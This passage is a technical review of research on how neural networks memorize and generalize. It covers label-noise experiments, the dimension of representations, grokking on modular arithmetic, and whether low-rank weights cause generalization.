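$$s(t) = \frac{\hat s}{1 + \left(\frac{\hat s}{\epsilon} - 1\right)e^{-2\hat s t/\tau}}$$

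where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped and reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2\hat s}\ln\left(\frac{\hat s}{\epsilon} - 1\right)$$

so strong modes emerge much earlier than weak ones.

If 100 examples have mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1 and share one target output, also of length 1, the data contain a single mode of strength 10. If each example instead has its own target of length 1, perpendicular to the others, there are 100 modes of strength 1. The squared strengths add up to 100 in both cases, but with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the strong mode is half learned at $0.46\tau$, while the weak ones take until $3.45\tau$, 7.5 times as long. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes this difference as memorization spreading the same total signal over many modes.

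Real data mix the two, so Lampinen and Ganguli add random noise to targets that follow a simple pattern. When a network has as many outputs as inputs, the noise alone produces modes with strengths between 0 and 2. A pattern of strength below 1 produces no mode distinguishable from the noise, while a pattern of strength 3 produces a mode of strength 3.33, closely aligned with the true one. With the same $\epsilon$ as before, the network has learned half of this mode by $1.22\tau$ and half of the strongest noise mode by $1.90\tau$, so stopping training between those times captures the pattern with little of the noise.

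The formula also gives the dimension of the hidden layer over the course of training. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the two layers of weights start out balanced, the variances in the hidden layer are proportional to the strengths $s(t)$. The strengths all start at $\epsilon$, so the variances start out equal and the participation ratio starts at its maximum. It falls as the shared pattern emerges, then rises as the network fits the noise.

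Part of the argument carries over to nonlinear networks. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) point out that each training step averages the weight adjustments from individual examples. Correctly labelled cat images produce similar adjustments, which add up, while randomly labelled images produce conflicting ones, which largely cancel. Their measurements on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, confirmed that correctly labelled examples dominate the label-dependent part of the adjustments early in training. But the argument depends on small initial weights. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) found that large initial weights harm generalization in deep linear networks when data are scarce.

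### The preference for low rank

In a two-layer linear network, weight decay adds a second pressure toward using few modes. To produce a mode of strength $s$, the layers need weights $a$ and $b$ along that mode with $ab = s$. Weight decay penalizes $\frac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, which is smallest when $a = b = \sqrt{s}$ and then equals $s$. The smallest total penalty is therefore the sum of the strengths. In the example with 100 inputs, this penalty is 10 for the shared target and 100 for the separate targets. Weight decay favours any low-rank pattern that fits the data, including a spurious one.

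It does not prevent memorization, because training can still produce high-rank weights if lowering the loss requires them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained three types of network on true and on random labels, keeping the learning rate constant so that its schedule could not explain the results. The weight matrices of the inner layers had low rank with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. Neighbouring layers also became aligned, even without weight decay. This alignment lasted when the labels were true but disappeared later in training when they were random. These results support a link between memorization and high weight rank, but the rank of the weights does not determine the dimension of the activations.

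### The information bottleneck dispute

According to the earlier information bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps the information that helps predict the label and discards the rest. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby estimated how many bits each layer's activations carried about the input and about the label throughout training. They reported that their networks first fitted the labels and then entered a compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They argued that this compression was related to how well the networks generalized.

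Their networks used the tanh function, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression phase depended on this choice and that networks could generalize without compression. According to *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018), Saxe's group found no compression phase in networks with ReLU, a more common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

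In a tanh network, estimated information can fall only because the weights grow. Researchers estimate information by sorting activations into bins and treating values in the same bin as identical. If two inputs reach a neuron as 0.3 and 0.4, its outputs are 0.29 and 0.38, which fall into different bins of width 0.05. If the weights grow tenfold, the same inputs arrive as 3 and 4, and the outputs of 0.995 and 0.999 share a bin, which lowers the estimate.

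Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that better estimates would reveal compression in ReLU networks too. But better estimates would not resolve the difficulty, because as long as every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input exactly and the true information about it cannot fall. An estimate can fall only because the researcher treats similar activations as equal, so it measures how tightly the activations cluster. In 2023, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark described the claim about compression as "sensitive to technical details". The evidence no longer supports a compression phase in every network that generalizes. In any case, information and dimension differ, because points on a curve can carry as many bits as points on a sheet.

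### Networks trained on wrong labels

A more direct test is to train networks on deliberately corrupted labels, since a network can fit those labels only by memorizing them. Ma and colleagues gave 40% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 a randomly chosen wrong label. After each pass through the data, they estimated local intrinsic dimension in the second-to-last layer, averaging over 1,280 images in ten batches.

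With clean labels, the dimension fell and then levelled off while test accuracy rose. With corrupted labels, the dimension fell less far and then climbed, while test accuracy rose and then dropped as the network fitted the wrong labels. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends on two more data sets. The fall and rise match the curve that the linear theory implies for the participation ratio, although local intrinsic dimension is a different measure. Ma and colleagues suggest that as training moves a cat image mislabelled as a dog towards the dog images, it becomes an outlier among them, and the space around it needs extra dimensions to accommodate it.

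They then used the turning point to decide when to change the training labels. When the dimension rose more than two standard deviations above its recent average, their method restored the previous checkpoint and began replacing the given labels with a blend of those labels and the network's own predictions. With 40% of the labels wrong, this raised test accuracy from 73.5% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.5% to 98.5% on MNIST.

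The improvement is weaker evidence about dimension than it looks. The weight on the given labels is

$$\alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{\text{current dimension}}{\text{lowest dimension so far}}\right)$$

where $i$ is the current pass through the data and $T$ the total number of passes. Halfway through training, $\alpha$ is 0.61 if the dimension has not risen at all and 0.55 if it has risen by a fifth. Most of the shift away from the given labels therefore comes from the passage of time, and the dimension mainly decides when the shift begins. One of the competing methods in the same experiments also had a low dimension at 60% noise, but its accuracy was poor because it had failed to fit the data. Low dimension can mean that a network has learned too little.

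Stephenson and colleagues used a different measure and found the opposite change, with dimension falling as the networks memorized the random labels. They trained several image classifiers without weight decay, mostly on CIFAR-100, and shuffled half of the labels in their main experiments. They grouped the images by label and measured each group's effective dimension, which counts the directions that matter for separating it from the other groups. At the point of best test accuracy, the groups of randomly labelled images were still about as hard to separate as unstructured points, and the network classified many of these images under their true labels, which it had not received. By the end of training, the network had grouped these images by their random labels, and the dimension and radius of those groups had fallen sharply.

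The two results are compatible because they describe different sets of points. Ma and colleagues looked at the neighbourhood of each image regardless of its label, while Stephenson and colleagues looked at all the training images that share a label. A network can pull together the images that share a random label and still leave each image in a high-dimensional neighbourhood. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) also linked memorization to a lower dimension, but in input space. It estimated the dimension of the regions of possible images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, and found that it was lower after training on random labels.

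Newer counts are mixed, even within one study. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) counted the directions that hold 99% of the variance in each labelled group. As they corrupted more labels, the count rose in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. It fell in AlexNet, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Some of the increases may have little to do with learning. A group with corrupted labels contains images from every true class, so it would be more varied in almost any representation.

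The result depends on the layer as well as the measure. In Stephenson and colleagues' networks, the change came abruptly in the last few layers, while the early layers still arranged images by their true classes. To test whether memorization was confined to those late layers, they reset only the last convolutional layer of a fully trained VGG-16 to its weights from earlier in training. The network recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached during training, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights.

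*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion without measuring dimension. It checked whether inputs that are nearest neighbours in one network's representation are also close in another's. In wide networks, moderate label noise hardly changed the hidden representations but strongly changed the outputs just before the network converts them to probabilities. Measuring dimension in an early or middle layer could therefore miss memorization altogether.

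### Decoding true labels from networks that memorized

If the early layers keep the true classes apart, we should be able to recover true labels from a network whose own answers are mostly wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy did this with a simple probe that uses the same corrupted labels as the network. For each class, they took all the training images with that label, right or wrong, and found the directions that account for 99% of the variance in one layer's representations. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's representation.

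The table compares each network's test accuracy with that of the probe on its best layer. "80% corrupted" means each label had an 80% chance of being redrawn at random. A redrawn label is sometimes correct, so about 72% of the labels were wrong in the data sets with ten classes.

| Network and data | Network, 40% corrupted | Probe, 40% corrupted | Network, 80% corrupted | Probe, 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
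| Fully connected, MNIST | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4% | 81.9% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the probe itself. At 80% corruption with ten classes, 28% of the images labelled "7" really are sevens, while each other digit makes up only 8%. A method that summarizes the whole group can still detect the excess of sevens, but a network that fits every label separately doesn't benefit from sevens being the most common digit. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran a control experiment that supports this explanation. They applied the same probe to an untrained network with random weights, and it still beat the memorizing network above about 20% corruption. It is fairer to compare the probe's accuracy on trained and untrained representations. Training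 usually improved that accuracy on at least one layer, with exceptions such as the fully connected network on MNIST at 80% corruption.

The limits are less clear when every label is random. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the true labels to build probes on networks trained this way. In every model they tested, the probe did better on at least one layer than it did on an untrained network. But Umar and colleagues found that representations learned from random labels performed worse than random representations. The results may differ partly because Ketha and Ramaswamy counted the best of several layers, and early layers change least.

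Ketha and Ramaswamy's follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), tracked the probe over training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's own rose together to an early peak. As the network then fit the wrong labels, its accuracy dropped steeply, while the probe's usually dropped less and levelled off higher. The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe trained on the corrupted labels often declined along with the network's, so how much information a representation seems to contain depends on which probe is used.

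They then replaced each network's final weight matrix with one direction per class, computed from the last hidden layer's representations, again using only the corrupted labels. In most cases, this improved test accuracy without further training. ResNet-18 was the main exception, because its later layers held no more usable information than its outputs.

This edit substantially changes the network's answers to new images but leaves every dimension measure on the hidden layers unchanged. These measures can therefore indicate what a readout could extract, but not what the network's actual readout does extract. Conversely, a probe on an AlexNet trained on correct labels could reproduce randomly reassigned labels for many of its training images, although the network itself had never fitted them. To predict behaviour from geometry, a researcher also has to examine the readout, and comparing the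 readout's accuracy with a probe's requires labelled examples.

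## What contracts when a network groks

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers know in detail what a trained network computes. They can therefore work out how many directions the representations should need once the network generalizes, and compare that number with measurements made during training.

### The Fourier solution

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 activations. It then combines the two numbers, passes the result through a hidden layer of 512 neurons, and scores each of the 113 possible answers.

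The network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a dial on which each step of 1 moves the hand by 1/113 of a circle. Moving it 60 steps and then 70 more takes it once round and 17 steps further, and 17 is the right answer. The same works if each step moves the hand by $k/113$ of a circle, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the two moves turn the hand through the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The embeddings contain the sines and cosines of these angles, and the middle of the network multiplies them to get the position of the hand after both moves:

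$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A matching identity gives the sine. Each possible answer $c$ has its own position on the dial, at the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, and the readout scores it by how close that position is to the hand:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The readout therefore needs only two numbers from the hidden layer for each frequency, the cosine and sine of $\alpha+\beta$.

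A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 8 steps of 14/113 add up to almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

The readout matrix had a rank of approximately 10, as expected from five frequencies with two directions each. Nanda and colleagues halved the network's loss by keeping only the part of the hidden activations along those ten directions. Removing that part instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

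The hidden layer can span more dimensions than the readout uses. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were close to quadratic functions of the sines and cosines at one frequency. Leaving out constants, there are 12 independent functions of this kind per frequency, so five frequencies could span up to 60 dimensions, still far fewer than 512. A network that stores each training pair separately has no such limit, so the dimension of its hidden layer should fall if it switches to the Fourier solution.

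How far it should fall depends on the number of frequencies, which varies with the training set-up. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on the complete table for addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies, or 22 directions, the most that 23 distinct answers can span after centring. With the same number of neurons, using every frequency also separated right from wrong answers better than using a few. A network can therefore solve the task by a simple rule without using as few directions as possible.

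### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two further measures to trace the solution back through training. The restricted loss, calculated with only those frequencies left in the outputs, indicates how well the Fourier solution works by itself. The excluded loss, calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, indicates how well the network does without it. Together, the two measures divide the run into three phases. An epoch, normally one pass through the training data, was a single training step here.

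| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network comes to rely on the Fourier solution for the training pairs, but its performance on the test pairs barely changes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which masks the general one until cleanup. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay then removes the memorized solution because the Fourier solution fits the data with smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, a technique that discourages complex solutions. Weight decay is not always necessary, however.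 Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues point out that Tanishq Kumar and colleagues observed grokking on modular addition without it in 2023, while the weights were growing.

If the two solutions coexist during circuit formation, the dimension should fall mainly during cleanup. Suppose the Fourier solution gives ten directions a variance of 1 each, and the memorized one adds a variance of 0.1 in each of 100 others. The participation ratio is $20^2/11$, or about 36. Removing the memorized part lowers it to 10, although the Fourier part has not changed. The fall would coincide with the jump in test accuracy, and a dimension measure could miss the earlier formation of the circuit. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding and readout weights became concentrated on a few frequencies most sharply during cleanup.

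He et al. describe a similar sequence in networks trained on 75% of the pairs. At first, all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different rates. Weight decay then prunes all but the strongest, and test loss drops sharply. Because different neurons keep different frequencies, each neuron can become much simpler without the layer losing many directions.

### Intrinsic dimension during grokking

Brown and colleagues made an early measurement of representation compression during grokking. They trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division for up to 40,000 steps, varying the weight decay and the amount of training data. At intervals, they used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations.

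The Fourier solution should carry over to division. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) explains that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime has the same cyclic structure as adding hours on a clock. Modulo 97, every nonzero number is a power of 5, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents on a clock with 96 hours, and dividing subtracts them.

In the runs that grokked, intrinsic dimension dropped suddenly as validation accuracy jumped. Its minimum averaged 8.53 in these runs and 16.16 in the runs that never generalized. Activations after the first transformer block showed similar patterns. In some runs with little training data, where grokking came late, the dimension first spiked as validation accuracy began to rise and then fell below its earlier plateau. A monitor that flags only falls in dimension would have missed the start of the transition in those runs.

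The difference between the two averages does not isolate the effect of grokking, because weight decay and the amount of data also varied across the runs. Both affect whether a network groks within 40,000 steps. In Brown and colleagues' image classifiers, stronger weight decay lowered last-layer intrinsic dimension even though every classifier fitted its training set perfectly, so some of the gap between 8.53 and 16.16 may come from regularization. The drops within single runs are better evidence because the settings stayed fixed during each run.

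The value 8.53 also should not be read as an approximate count of the Fourier solution's ten directions, because TwoNN uses only the distances from each equation to its two nearest neighbours. If the last layer depended only on the answer, all equations with the same answer would have the same representation. In practice they would form a tight cluster, and an equation's two nearest neighbours would usually belong to the same cluster. TwoNN would then measure the small variation within clusters, while a participation ratio over the same activations would mainly measure how the clusters are arranged around a set of circles. The two measures could therefore both fall during grokking for different reasons.

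### Counting linear pieces and compressing weights

Two other measures track more directly how the network's computation simplifies. One is the linear mapping number, which Liu, Zhong and Tegmark used to count the linear functions between the first hidden layer and the outputs of a three-layer network. For each pair of inputs, they moved in a straight line from one input's activations to the other's and measured how straight a path the outputs followed. A pair scores 1 if a single linear function could serve both inputs, and near 0 if the outputs curve strongly along the way.

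The scores for all pairs of inputs form a matrix, and the linear mapping number is the exponential of the entropy of that matrix's normalized eigenvalues. This is the formula for effective rank, applied to similarities in behaviour. If 90 inputs fall into three groups of 30, with perfect scores within groups and zeros between them, the linear mapping number is 3.

On addition modulo 31, the network had memorized its training pairs by about step 200 and generalized at about step 7,600. The linear mapping number fell steadily in between, and its relation to test loss was nearly linear, while that of the overall size of the weights was more complicated. The steady fall occurred only at the first hidden layer. At the embedding and the second hidden layer, the number levelled off soon after memorization.

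A dimension measure describes where the representations lie, but not what later layers do with the space between them, so the linear mapping number can change when the set of points does not. This number does not simply fall as a network generalizes. On a task that combines two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, it rose briefly after the network had generalized and then fell again, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct solutions. One treats 0-and-1 and 1-and-0 as the same case, which gives three cases for each of five digits, or 15 in total. The other treats them separately, which gives four cases per digit, or 20 in total. They did not inspect the network to confirm this, but if they are right, complexity can rise as a network moves from one correct solution to another.

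DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the description length of a network's weights. Trained weights retain a lot of random detail from initialization, which an ordinary compression program has to store. They therefore simplified the network first, rounding its weights and replacing its weight matrices with low-rank approximations wherever this saved space. They searched over different amounts of rounding and rank reduction, accepting a version only if its training loss stayed within a fixed distance of the original's. The size of the smallest file that a standard compression program produced from an accepted version is an upper bound on the network's description length.

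They applied this to transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In regularized networks, the description length rose during memorization and fell as they generalized. In unregularized networks, it generally rose and stayed high, and none of them generalized. The effective rank of the weight matrices also fell as the regularized networks generalized, but stayed close to its maximum in the unregularized ones. This is weight-rank compression, and in some runs it was partly a result of the training loss, which penalized effective rank.

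Description length measures the information in the weights of all layers, including how precisely each weight must be stored. Dimension measures on activations do not capture that precision. A network could keep its representations along ten directions and still need many digits per weight to place the points correctly. But description length, unlike a spectrum of activations, depends heavily on how well the weights are compressed. Rounding alone gave file sizes about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in some networks trained with weight decay. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat curve.

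The results also do not guarantee that the networks will generalize. DeMoss and colleagues used a theorem that puts an upper limit on the error on new examples, based on the training error, the description length and the number of training examples. For addition, with about 2,550 training pairs, this limit is useful only if the network fits into roughly 640 bytes, and none of the networks was that small, even after compression. The fall in description length accompanied generalization in these runs, but the theorem does not explain why the networks reached perfect test accuracy.

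### Grokking and steady training

All these comparisons are between early and late checkpoints from the same kind of run, so they can't show whether the contraction is specific to grokking or also occurs in networks that generalize without delay. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks of both kinds. They kept the data, architecture and regularization the same and varied the scale of the initial weights. Large initial weights led to grokking, while small ones led to steady training, in which test accuracy followed training accuracy with little delay.

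The experiments used two tasks. One was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the pairs in the training set. The other, from physics, was to classify black-and-white grids of 16 by 16 cells, which represent tiny magnets that point up or down. The network had to decide whether a grid came from an ordered state, in which neighbouring magnets tend to align, or a disordered one.

Grokking and steady training produced the same features on both tasks. On the grids, the activations of the final layer's neurons closely followed the energy, a physical quantity that depends on how many neighbours differ. On modular addition, each neuron concentrated on the sine and cosine of one frequency. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured this concentration with the reciprocal of the participation ratio, computed over a neuron's Fourier components instead of over directions in activation space. A neuron with two equal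 components scores 0.5, and the averages were 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady training.

The networks differed in how many weights they could lose and remain accurate. Manning-Coe and colleagues set a growing share of the smallest weights in each layer to zero, averaged the accuracy over all shares to get $a$, and defined compressibility as $1/(1-a)$. A network that keeps perfect accuracy until 90% of its weights are gone and then fails completely has a compressibility of 10. On modular addition, steadily trained networks became more compressible as their initial weights got smaller, and ended up more compressible than the grokked ones. The grids showed no clear relation of this kind. On modular addition, the advantage disappeared when each training step used 200 examples instead of 64.

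Grokking thus does not necessarily produce a more compact network than ordinary training, and a more compact network does not necessarily have cleaner features. In one set-up with ten times the weight decay and small initial weights, 95% of the weights could be removed with a 5% drop in accuracy. But the concentration on single frequencies fell almost tenfold, which suggests that the Fourier solution was breaking down. Pruning measures redundancy in the weights, so these results do not settle whether grokking and ordinary training produce representations of different dimension.

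During grokking on modular addition, compressibility peaked at 67% above its final level shortly after test accuracy began to rise, then declined while the neurons kept concentrating on single frequencies. This concentration had been increasing throughout the plateau before the jump, consistent with the circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues described. On the grids, neither the features nor compressibility changed noticeably during the plateau, and Manning-Coe and colleagues found that training there mostly shrank the weights until the transition. Whether hidden progress precedes grokking therefore depends on the task, so a measure that detects it in modular arithmetic may have nothing to detect in other tasks.

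### Two speeds of learning

Test accuracy can jump because the representations suddenly improve, or because they improve slowly and the readout only later makes good use of them. Chou and colleagues analysed the encoder and the readout separately to distinguish these possibilities. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on three tasks, with three random seeds each. The tasks were addition modulo 113, composing rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three unknown positions in a string of 40 binary values.

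They were testing Kumar and colleagues' explanation of grokking. In this explanation, the network first learns almost entirely by adjusting its readout, while its features stay close to their random starting point and begin to change substantially only at the transition. The strictest version implies that the critical dimension, the number of dimensions needed to keep the classes linearly separable, should stay flat until grokking begins and then drop.

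Instead, it fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20% to 80% of the total fall on training inputs came before the onset. On test inputs, the range was about 5% to 50%. Chou and colleagues define the onset early, as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its final maximum (or 60% accuracy on sparse parity, where guessing already gives 50%). With a 95% threshold, more of the fall would come before the onset.

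These shares include the period when the network is still learning its training examples, so not all of the progress they measure is hidden behind a flat test curve. At the low end of the range for test inputs, 5%, nearly all the improvement on new inputs comes after the onset, which is not far from what the strict account implies. The sparse-parity transformer is weak evidence either way, since it grokked in only one of its three runs.

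The fall in critical dimension involved representation compression in the sense used here. In both architectures, the variation within classes decreased in effective dimension and radius. The arrangement of the classes relative to one another also changed, but differently in each architecture. In fully connected networks, the directions of the class centres became more similar, while the directions of variation around them became less similar. In transformers, both changes went the other way. Networks can therefore show the same delayed jump in accuracy and the same fall in dimension while reorganizing their representations differently.

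A gradual fall in critical dimension is compatible with the sudden drop in intrinsic dimension that Brown and colleagues saw. Critical dimension can fall because classes shrink or move apart, whereas TwoNN does not use class labels. The two groups also trained different networks on different tasks, so these experiments don't show whether the two measures would diverge in the same run.

To study the readout, Chou and colleagues measured how well similarities between representations match the labels. The match is good when examples with the same label have similar representations and examples with different labels do not. A new linear readout trained on such representations would improve quickly at first. Before grokking, the match was much better on training inputs than on test inputs. The gap was typically widest between the point where training accuracy reached about 99% and the onset of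 grokking, and it then shrank towards zero. It was substantially smaller in comparison runs that generalized without a long delay. Chou and colleagues conclude that updates to the readout favour the training examples until the representations match the labels about as well on test inputs.

This measurement uses only the encoder's activations, not the readout's weights. Its link to readout learning is exact only under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed encoder and a readout that starts from zero. The gap is therefore also evidence about the representations, which at that stage were better organized by label for training inputs than for new ones. It is less clear evidence that the readout itself limits generalization.

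A further experiment by Chou and colleagues complicates the conclusion that grokking and steady training lead to the same features. They froze the encoders of networks trained on modular addition and fitted linear probes to predict the difference of the two numbers instead of their sum. Late in training, the probes were more accurate on encoders that had grokked than on those that had generalized without delay. The two kinds of run also differed in the scale of the final layer, the learning rate and sometimes the amount of data, so the delay itself may not be the cause. Still, two networks that get the same sums right can differ in how well a linear probe can predict other quantities from their representations.

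### Delayed generalization from unusual training recipes

Outside small algorithmic tasks, researchers usually have to induce grokking. In 2022, Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark produced it on the handwritten digits of MNIST by enlarging the initial weights and using only a small part of the training set. Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times the usual size and 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy rose late and reached only about 80%, while much simpler methods can reach about 98% on MNIST.

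The representations got worse during the delay. The critical dimension rose and a linear probe's accuracy fell. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe. With standard initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and these warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues call the original result spurious grokking because the training recipe damaged the representations and the readout overfitted them. They changed the initial weights and the amount of data together, so how much each contributed is unclear.

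They reached a similar diagnosis for epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during one training run. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. As test accuracy declined after its first peak, critical dimension rose and the probe stopped improving. The probe was still more accurate than the network when measured against the correct labels, so the readout was using the representations poorly. When test accuracy recovered, representations matched the assigned labels better for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones, so the recovery did not mean that the network had stopped fitting the errors. With clean labels, test accuracy did not dip.

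Calling some cases of grokking spurious and others genuine is partly a matter of judgement, because grokking on modular addition also depends on the training setup. Chou and colleagues removed it by changing the output scale and, in some cases, the amount of data. A firmer distinction is whether representations improve or deteriorate during the delay. Before test accuracy rose, critical dimension was falling on modular addition but rising on MNIST. Test accuracy eventually improved in both cases, so a network can generalize late without its representations having contracted steadily beforehand.

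## Whether compression causes generalization or follows it

A fall in rank could cause a network to switch from memorizing to generalizing. Alternatively, the network could learn the general solution first and then lose the directions it no longer needs. In either case, rank would fall around the time test accuracy jumps. Most of the interventions that could distinguish these explanations act on weights, so they mainly provide evidence about weight-rank compression.

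### The case for low rank as a cause

Weight decay speeds up grokking and lowers the rank of weight matrices. Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers with different weight decays, and 29 of 30 runs at 1.0 grokked within 25,000 steps, but none of the six runs at 0.1 or 0.3 did.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a network might memorize first and generalize later. A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into a score for each possible answer. Once a network fits its training examples, it can lower the loss further by raising the scores of the right answers, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours efficient circuits, which produce high scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the general circuit is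 more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and later shifts its weights to the general circuit.

The general circuit should need a smaller squared norm than the memorizing circuit only when there is enough data. Each extra example increases the norm needed for memorizing, while a rule that already covers the example needs no increase. Suppose the general circuit needs a squared norm of 900 and the memorizing circuit needs 0.6 per example. The general circuit then has the smaller squared norm only above 1,500 examples.

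Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this and confirmed both on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory implies. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy.

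Circuit efficiency concerns the size of the weights, so connecting it to rank requires a further argument. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* offers one, suggesting that a network might memorize first and then generalize because weight decay keeps pushing rank down. In its experiments on modular addition, networks trained without weight decay did not seem to develop low-rank solutions. However, when the training set contained 90% of the data, generalization coincided with a fall in effective rank even without weight decay.

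DeMoss and colleagues penalized effective rank directly by adding 0.1 times the spectral entropy of the weights (the logarithm of effective rank) to the training loss. They also kept ordinary weight decay and added random noise to the weights at every step, which stops a network from storing information in the fine detail of a weight. These networks grokked on all four modular tasks and had the lowest effective ranks and shortest descriptions of any in the study. The regularizer clearly produced simpler networks, but the experiment cannot show that low rank made them generalize, because networks with weight decay alone also grokked and no run used the rank penalty by itself.

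As a cleaner test, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaces weight decay with a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions. A fully connected network trained with this penalty grokked addition modulo 97, and a weaker penalty meant a longer delay before generalization. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the loss, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty strength, so halving the penalty doubles the delay. However, a penalty that favours setting individual weights to zero worked as well. Shrinking every entry of a matrix by the same factor also lowers the nuclear norm, but leaves the effective rank unchanged.

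*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft, gives an example in which rank fell very early. Li trained transformers that normalize their queries and keys, the activations that determine which tokens draw on which others. Shrinking the query and key weights does not change what such a network computes. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, which never changes their ratio. For example, it can turn 10 and 1 into 5 and 0.5. Li's method subtracts the same amount from each, which can turn 10 and 1 into 9 and 0.

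With 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, Li's method cut the stable rank of the query and key matrices from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary weight decay, the rank stayed near 25 and accuracy was still below 50% at that point. Li notes that the draft lacks results from repeated runs and does not establish a causal link. Low rank in query matrices may also be weak evidence of generalization. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers, the query matrices had rank 4 even in runs that never grokked, because only one query in each of the four attention heads affects the answer.

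### Timing and comparison runs

All 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's grokking transformers memorized their training data within 250 steps, while the onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. So if compression followed memorization, it would occur at about the same step in every run.

The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden layer of 512 neurons fell twice. Weight decay caused the first fall, which was unrelated to grokking. It multiplied the random initial weights by 0.999 at every step, leaving only 2% of their size by step 4,000. Because random weights spread over all directions, their decay alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. Anyone who mistook this fall for the compression linked to grokking would conclude that compression comes thousands of steps before generalization.

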